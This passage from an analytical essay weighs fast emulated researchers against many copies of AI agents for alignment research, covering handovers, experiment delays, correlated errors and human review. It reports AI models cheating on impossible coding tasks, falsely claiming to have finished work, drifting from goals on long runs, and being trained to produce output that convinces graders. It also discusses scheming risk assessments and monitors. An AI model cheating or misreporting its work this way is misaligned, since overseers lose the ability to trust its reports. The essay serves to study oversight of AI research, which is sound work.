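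Even on practical tasks, the trend may look better in tests than at work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its staff's use of agents. He finds that the length of real research tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. He attributes the gap to evaluators choosing tasks that a program can grade, which tend to be tidier than ordinary work. OpenAI's staff may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it was.

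An agent with a one-week horizon can still work for a year. At 8.5 times human speed, it would do 8.5 years of work in that time, the equivalent of 425 week-long tasks. These would amount to 8.5 years of continuous thought only if each task could continue from where the previous one stopped.

### Passing the work on through notes

The simplest way to join short sessions is for each agent to leave notes for the next. Scientists already do this when they publish papers, and the agents in Anthropic's August study did it on a shared forum. A chain of notes is still serial, because each session must wait for the previous one to end.

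Notes work best when someone can check each step. Suppose a project has ten successive week-long steps, and an agent succeeds at each half of the time. If a program can recognise failures, as a proof checker does for mathematicians, the agent can retry failed steps and needs about 20 attempts in total. If nobody can recognise a failure, the next agent builds on the mistake, and the chance that all ten steps are right is about one in 1,000. Finding the right concept for an AI system's goals is usually closer to this second case.

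Notes can also leave out something important, such as a half-formed suspicion or the real reason for abandoning an approach. The table below gives the chance that a project completes all its handovers without such a loss, if each session lasts a week.

| Chance that one handover loses nothing important | Five-year project (about 250 handovers) | 25-year project (about 1,250 handovers) |
|---|---|---|
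| 99% | 8% | Less than 0.001% |
| 99.9% | 78% | 29% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 88% |

The table overstates the risk if later agents can notice and repair a gap, as scientists often do. People also forget things during a long project. But the table does show why longer sessions would help. If each session lasted a year, a 25-year project would need only 24 handovers, and even with a 1% risk of loss at each handover, it would have a 79% chance of losing nothing.

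A more ambitious idea is to avoid the long chain altogether. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people or AI systems can do complex thinking by dividing it into small pieces, each of which a worker can complete while knowing little about the rest. Christiano's approach to alignment relied on a similar idea. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he described experiments on whether people could answer very broad questions given enough time and resources.

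If factored cognition worked for theory, running more copies could replace most of the speed of faster minds. Suppose that a worker splits a question into five subquestions, other workers split each of those into five, and this continues for four levels, which leaves 625 small questions at the bottom. Including the workers who divide the questions and combine the answers, the tree has 781 positions. If dividing a question, answering it or combining the results each takes a week, the project would finish in nine weeks, with four spent dividing the work, one answering the smallest questions and four combining the answers. The same project contains more than 15 years of work.

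The nonprofit Ought tested parts of this hypothesis with people between about 2018 and 2020. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an experiment with short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was sound. The group could identify some bad arguments because false claims tended to need an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about the same step, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments of only a few steps. Ought expected clearer guidelines and larger argument trees to improve the results.

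The experiment used untrained people and simple material, so it does not show that factored cognition fails for experts or for current AI. It also tested an easier job than research, because someone else had already written the arguments and divided them into steps. In a conceptual problem, the worker at the top of the tree has to choose good subquestions before knowing what the answer looks like. A physicist in 1907 could have divided the study of gravity into hundreds of subquestions without asking whether a falling person feels their own weight.

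### What the mathematics results show

AI systems became much better at mathematics in 2026. In July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest set in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026, and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch's capability index, compared with 164 for software engineering.

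Benchmark problems have known answers, but AI has also worked on open ones. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which also produced its claimed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company's announcement, includes proofs for many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports OpenAI's warning that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, people have to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the theorem mathematicians care about.

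That last check can matter a great deal. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave an AI system 700 questions that a database of Paul Erdős's problems listed as open. Mathematicians graded 200 of its most promising answers and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 that answered what Erdős had meant to ask. For eight of those 13, someone had already published a solution. Most of the other 50 were correct only because of how the problem was worded. The system was much older than the one OpenAI used in October, so the proportion may have improved, but a correct answer still would not always be a useful one.

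These results weaken the case for long serial thought in one respect. People had worked on some of the problems for decades. If the proofs hold up, AI found them in far less time, with as many as 10,000 agents working at once on Navier–Stokes. The decades of human work must then have included a lot of searching that could have been done in parallel, and the same may be true of Soares's examples.

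They are weaker evidence about finding concepts, because people had already stated each problem precisely. But the two kinds of work can overlap. Grothendieck, for example, invented concepts that mathematicians still use while working on the Weil conjectures, which were precisely stated. It would therefore be a good sign of conceptual progress by AI if mathematicians adopted new definitions from the 722 manuscripts for their own problems.

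Alignment researchers often don't have a precise question to work on, and current models are not very good at working out what people want. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of a newer OpenAI model, Zvi writes that the model can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted it to do. He also warns that it is good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression of one model, but it is consistent with METR's results on judgement.

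Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested a more direct test: giving an AI system only what physicists knew before general relativity and seeing whether it can discover the theory. Researchers could run the test with one agent that works for a long time and with many that work briefly, using the same total computation in each case. If the many short runs succeeded, that would be strong evidence that copies can do the kind of work Soares thinks needs years of thought. The main difficulty would be keeping every hint of later physics out of the training data.

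## Experiments and human review as limits on both approaches

Alignment researchers learn much of what they know by training AI models and watching how they behave, whereas Einstein finished general relativity with almost no new data. Making an AI researcher think faster or running more copies of it doesn't shorten a training run. It also doesn't speed up the people who must read the results afterwards and decide whether to believe them.

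### Computers that seem slow

Everything outside a fast mind seems slow to it, including its own experiments. The table shows how long some experiments would seem to last for researchers who think at different speeds.

| Experiment | Calendar time | At 5x | At 100x | At 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run in Anthropic's August study | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours | 2 days | 3 weeks |
| A two-day test of an AI agent | 48 hours | 10 days | 200 days | 5.5 years |
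| A week-long test | 1 week | 5 weeks | 1.9 years | 19 years |
| Training a large model | 3 months | 15 months | 25 years | 250 years |

Salamon and Shulman count this slowness as an advantage. In her talk, Salamon repeats Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The joke reflects a worry that cheaper computing lets people build powerful AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works.

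Faster chips would speed up both emulations and the programs they study. If new chips double both speeds, an emulation gets no more computing per day of thought, while a human researcher gets twice as much. Salamon concludes that Moore's law would stop from the emulations' perspective, which would help them keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would also have 1,500 subjective years in every 18 months.

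This works only while better hardware makes emulations faster. If their speed stayed at about 5x, extra chips would again give them more computing power per subjective day. Yudkowsky's threshold would then drop by a point every seven and a half subjective years.

Salamon expects a shortage of computing to push emulations towards theory, but that shortage would affect human-speed copies just as much. Greenblatt and Lifland compare two imaginary companies, one with human staff and one automated. The first has 2,500 chip-years of computing per researcher-year, while the second has only one. The automated company's ratio would be the same if all its extra researcher-years came from copies. The difference is that a fast mind can think more than a human-speed copy before each result arrives.

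### What the waiting costs

The same slowness holds up alignment research that depends on experiments. Suppose a project needs *R* rounds, and each has to finish before the next can start. If a round takes *t* days of thought at human speed and an experiment lasting *e* days, then at speed factor *s*

calendar time = *R* × (*t* / *s* + *e*).

Suppose a project takes 100 rounds, each with a week of thought at human speed and a 48-hour experiment. A person needs 900 days to finish it. A mind at 5x speed needs 340 days, one at 100x needs 207 and one at 1,000x needs 201. The increase from 100x to 1,000x saves only six days because the experiments alone take 200.

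Developers could pause a fast mind while each experiment runs, or it could spend those five and a half subjective years studying earlier results and preparing for every likely outcome. If that let it learn as much from 50 rounds as it otherwise would from 100, the project would take 100 days. It is hard to know how far thought can replace experiments. Trammell's engineers would need a good simulator of their production line to avoid slow tests, and the obvious substitute for a large AI model is a smaller one, which may behave differently.

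With enough chips, copies could run all 100 experiments at once if no experiment depends on another, and finish in nine days after a week of planning and two days of experiments. One mind at 1,000x with the same chips would need less than three days, because it could plan all 100 in 17 hours. If each experiment depends on the one before, the copies again need 900 days.

Developers can sometimes shorten a single training run by spreading it over more chips. But each training step adjusts the model that the previous step produced, so the steps must run in order and extra chips eventually stop helping.

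### Failures that appear only after days

Some experiments are slow because the behaviour they test is slow to appear. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model designed to work alone for very long periods misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. It also reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs.

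Researchers could avoid long tests if they could predict long runs from short ones, but real failures don't occur with a fixed probability at each step. If an agent had a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, regardless of what had happened before, it would complete 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes one study in which failures clustered at a particular stage of the work. In another, coding agents showed measurable signs of strain before they failed. If such signs are reliable, researchers could stop some tests early.

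The kind of failure also changes with the length of the task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) draws on more than 3,100 runs by agents built on several families of models. As tasks became longer, poor planning and forgetting became the main problems. Early mistakes in dividing up a job affected agents' later actions, and agents lost track of constraints as their record of the work grew. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes models that do extremely well on single-question tests, but many of these models drift from their goals under pressure from a long context.

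Researchers have suggested dividing a long objective into parts that are easier to align, or training agents to check periodically whether they are still on course. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), no benchmark in the literature it reviews measures whether either method preserves an agent's objective over hours or days.

If a fault appears only on the seventh day of an agent's work, testing a repair takes a week. A researcher can then make at most 52 successive attempts in a year, whether they think at 1x or 1,000x speed. With enough hardware, copies could test 1,000 repairs in the first week, but none of those repairs could build on another's results.

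Running many copies of the tested agent is the best way to find rare faults. If a fault appears in one of every 1,000 week-long runs, 1,000 simultaneous runs have a 63% chance of revealing it, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. Finding it by running one copy at a time would take 19 years on average. But no number of week-long runs would show what the agent does in its second week.

Researchers could save an agent's state on the sixth day and rerun only the last day with each repair. This would speed up the search for a repair that works, but a repaired agent might have behaved differently from the start, so the final version would still need a full week of testing. They could also run the tested agent faster. At 2.5 times the usual speed, a week of its work would take less than three days, unless it spent much of the week waiting for training runs or for people to reply.

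### Convincing work that is wrong

A fast mind can avoid some of these delays by turning to theory, but theoretical work is harder for people to check. Carlsmith would start with empirical work because much of it looks like normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. Even in empirical work, someone has to judge what the experiments imply about a more powerful system, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about those judgements.

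In one plan, each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether to deploy the next. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is free of scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). To be useful, the assessment has to be accurate and show a low risk. The new agents then help assess their successors, so an error in one generation can affect all the later ones.

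Bowkis and colleagues focus on honest agents whose mistakes nobody notices. These mistakes could lead people to deploy a dangerous system after extensive checks. The paper sets aside cases where the plan fails because agents sabotage it, or because neither people nor agents find a way to align the next generation. If nobody finds a solution, people at least know that they have failed.

Such mistakes come from hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Writing a formal proof is not one of these tasks, because a computer can check the proof, and neither is spotting a bus in a photograph, because people get it right even if they can't explain how. But researchers may all be wrong in the same way when they judge how much an honesty test on a weak model reveals about a stronger one, or which lines of research deserve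 more time and computing.

Developers train agents partly on people's judgments of the agents' work. When a task is hard to supervise, this rewards whatever convinces the judges, so the remaining errors tend to be ones people miss. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* likewise attributes much of current models' misbehaviour to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training, rather than to coherent hidden goals.

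Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which companies gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise this behaviour because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody knows the right answer to an open alignment problem.

Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

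People still make most of the important judgements, but agents will probably take over more of them. In Wen and colleagues' study, agents tried to raise a score that people had defined. If agents also define the scores, a flaw in one score will affect every later study in which agents try to raise it.

### A thousand reports that agree

Even correct research can lead to a false conclusion if people combine it badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory is wrong, they could all be misleading. Anyone who counted them as ten independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident.

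Copies of one model are especially likely to produce such evidence because they share parameters and training data. Suppose people initially think a new model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. An agent examines it and always recognises a safe model, but misses the danger in an unsafe one 10% of the time. One reassuring report then lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to about 2.4%.

Now suppose that half of those misses come from a blind spot shared by every copy, and the rest are independent. If the model is unsafe, there is a 5% chance that the blind spot makes all the copies miss the danger.

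| Reports, all reassuring | Chance the model is unsafe, if all errors are independent | Chance the model is unsafe, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1 in 40 billion | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 1.2% |

The 999 additional reports only halve the risk, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the first one. Someone who assumed that the errors were independent would feel almost certain after ten reports, even though the risk would still be more than 1%.

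The 5% is invented, but researchers have measured shared errors on simpler tasks. If any two of *N* answers have errors with correlation *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates by small models. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were worth only 1.10 independent ones. By the formula, 1,000 would also be worth 1.10.

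Alignment agents would probably do somewhat better, because they can run different experiments instead of answering the same question repeatedly. Their data would then be partly independent, though they might still misinterpret it in the same ways.

Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the paper, made a related argument in a reply to Leike, and the argument also appears in the discussion of *Scalable oversight at Resolution*. He wrote that science corrects its errors because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that a field run by one model would lose this protection. He also doubted that people could pick out the uncertain judgements and check only those. An agent makes dozens of such judgements whenever it writes a program, including which results to plot.

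### One fast mind as its own reviewer

Speeding up one researcher doesn't replace independent review, because researchers who recheck their own work bring the same assumptions to it, and alignment researchers can't safely test those assumptions on a dangerous system. The extra time would still help, since in 1,000 subjective years a researcher could recheck every result many times and would catch mistakes that a hurried person would miss. Einstein took almost three years to return to the equations he had wrongly rejected. At 1,000x speed, those years would pass in about a day.

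A fast mind would also produce as much for people to review as the copies would. If each researcher-year yields five papers, one mind running at 1,000 times human speed would write 5,000 papers in a calendar year, and so would 1,000 copies running at human speed. If a reviewer needs two days to check each paper, checking a year's output would take 40 full-time reviewers a year.

Those reviewers could divide up the copies' papers more easily than a faster mind's. If the copies worked on separate questions, each reviewer could check 125 papers without reading the rest. In a thousand years of cumulative theory, later papers use concepts from earlier ones, so a reader has to learn them in order, and review has its own dependency depth. Physics students learn the main results of more than three centuries in about ten years, helped by textbooks that leave out most of the failed attempts. At that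 rate, they would need about 30 years to learn 1,000 years of new theory.

People could instead approve each step before the mind starts the next. If a step takes 20 days of thought at human speed and one day of review, even an infinitely fast mind would progress only 21 times as fast as a person whose work is reviewed the same way. The emulation argument avoids this limit by assuming that the emulated person can be trusted to work without review.

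That trust has some basis. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why people may find errors harder to spot in AI research than in human research, and not all of them apply to a faithful emulation.

| Source of hidden errors | Copies of an AI model | One very fast emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Training that rewards convincing people | Applies | Mostly absent, though people also like to persuade |
| Mistakes unlike human ones | Applies | Unlikely at first, more likely if the emulation drifts |
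| Errors shared across the research | Applies to every copy | Applies, because one person does all of it |
| More research than people can read | Applies | Applies |
| Arguments that people can't follow | More likely as models improve | More likely after centuries of work |

Ordinary human errors would remain as well. An emulated expert who found a wrong argument convincing might easily persuade human reviewers with similar training.

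### Help for the reviewers

People may respond to unreliable research by believing less of it. In the online discussion of the summary by Bowkis and colleagues, one reader expected reviewers to notice some bad work, realise there was more, and discount everything the agents produced. Millions of AI papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones. On this view, lost productivity is a greater danger than false confidence. At a discount of 1,000 to one, 1,000 researcher-years of work by copies would be worth one year of work by a trusted researcher.

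Agents could earn more trust if they made their work easier to check. In Anthropic's August study, Chen and colleagues used the agents' short papers to check the work, because there were too many methods for people to rerun. The system froze each paper before scoring the model, so the agent could not change its reasons afterwards. A monitoring program also rejected any method whose code differed from the paper in an important way.

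Good records help less if people have no time to read them. Another participant in the discussion had tried to build a display that would let one person oversee many agents. The display listed each project's hypothesis and the assumptions and datasets the project shared with others, and it let the reader repeat the work with one click. If three projects used the same faulty dataset, the reader would know to distrust all three. The participant had not yet found a version worth using.

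AI could also help people judge the work itself through scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person can settle it by judging one small step. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods are useful if each small question is easier to judge than the whole. But some small questions will still be hard to judge, such as how relevant an experiment is to the next generation of agents. Debate also works most naturally on a chain of logical deductions, while a safety assessment combines many uncertain estimates whose errors are related.

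Another method is to train agents on related tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. People would still have to recognise a better test to know whether the agent had succeeded, which was the original difficulty.

To greatly reduce how much people would have to read, Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents periodically produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. A separate agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the rest. More accurate predictions would indicate that the new studies were a better summary. But an accurate summary would also reproduce any error shared across the research.

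Leike is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that people should be able to follow the work of a human-level automated researcher, since alignment is their own field. He also proposes having models replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication would catch accidents and careless mistakes, but copies that share a blind spot would probably repeat the same error.

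Leike says that choices needing research taste take up a very small fraction of his team's time, so automating the engineering would help a great deal even if people kept making those choices. But he admits that his team spent much of 2025 trying to improve models' performance on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress.

Fast emulations might make good reviewers. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, an AI agent that acted once a second would seem to act about once every 17 minutes. The emulation could therefore study each action in detail and stop the agent in time. It would lose this advantage if the agent also ran on very fast hardware, and people would still have to trust the emulation.

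### A more varied set of minds

If copies of one model share too many errors, developers could use several models. The evidence so far suggests this helps only a little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for independent answers, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

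Larger groups of models have similar problems. *Hidden Clones* (2026) calculates that 17 models answering questions about images had the statistical weight of fewer than three independent voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model knew the answer, but voting could not identify which model was right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

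Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are more alike when the models are more accurate, come from the same developer, or share a basic design. All these studies used questions with known answers, so they don't show how often models would share an error in alignment research.

Emulations of different people should vary more than copies of one person. If their errors were only as correlated as those of human forecasters, 50 emulations would be equivalent to between three and eight independent judges, while any number of copies of one person might be equivalent to little more than one. This is a reason to scan many people if the research needs to be reliable, even if a project could get the same number of researcher-years by running its best researcher faster.

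Different people can still share a mistaken view of the whole problem. One reader of the summary by Bowkis and colleagues compared alignment to the mathematical models that banks used to price bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks had used data from a period when house prices had only risen to estimate how often loans would fail together. Each model worked well on that evidence, and better ways of combining the models would probably not have revealed the danger.

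The same reader described how aircraft flew into the ground in the 1980s and 1990s while their autopilots did exactly what the designers had specified. Engineers had thoroughly checked the automation against its specification, but pilots sometimes misunderstood what it was doing. It took researchers from outside engineering, who studied how people use machines, to identify the problem.
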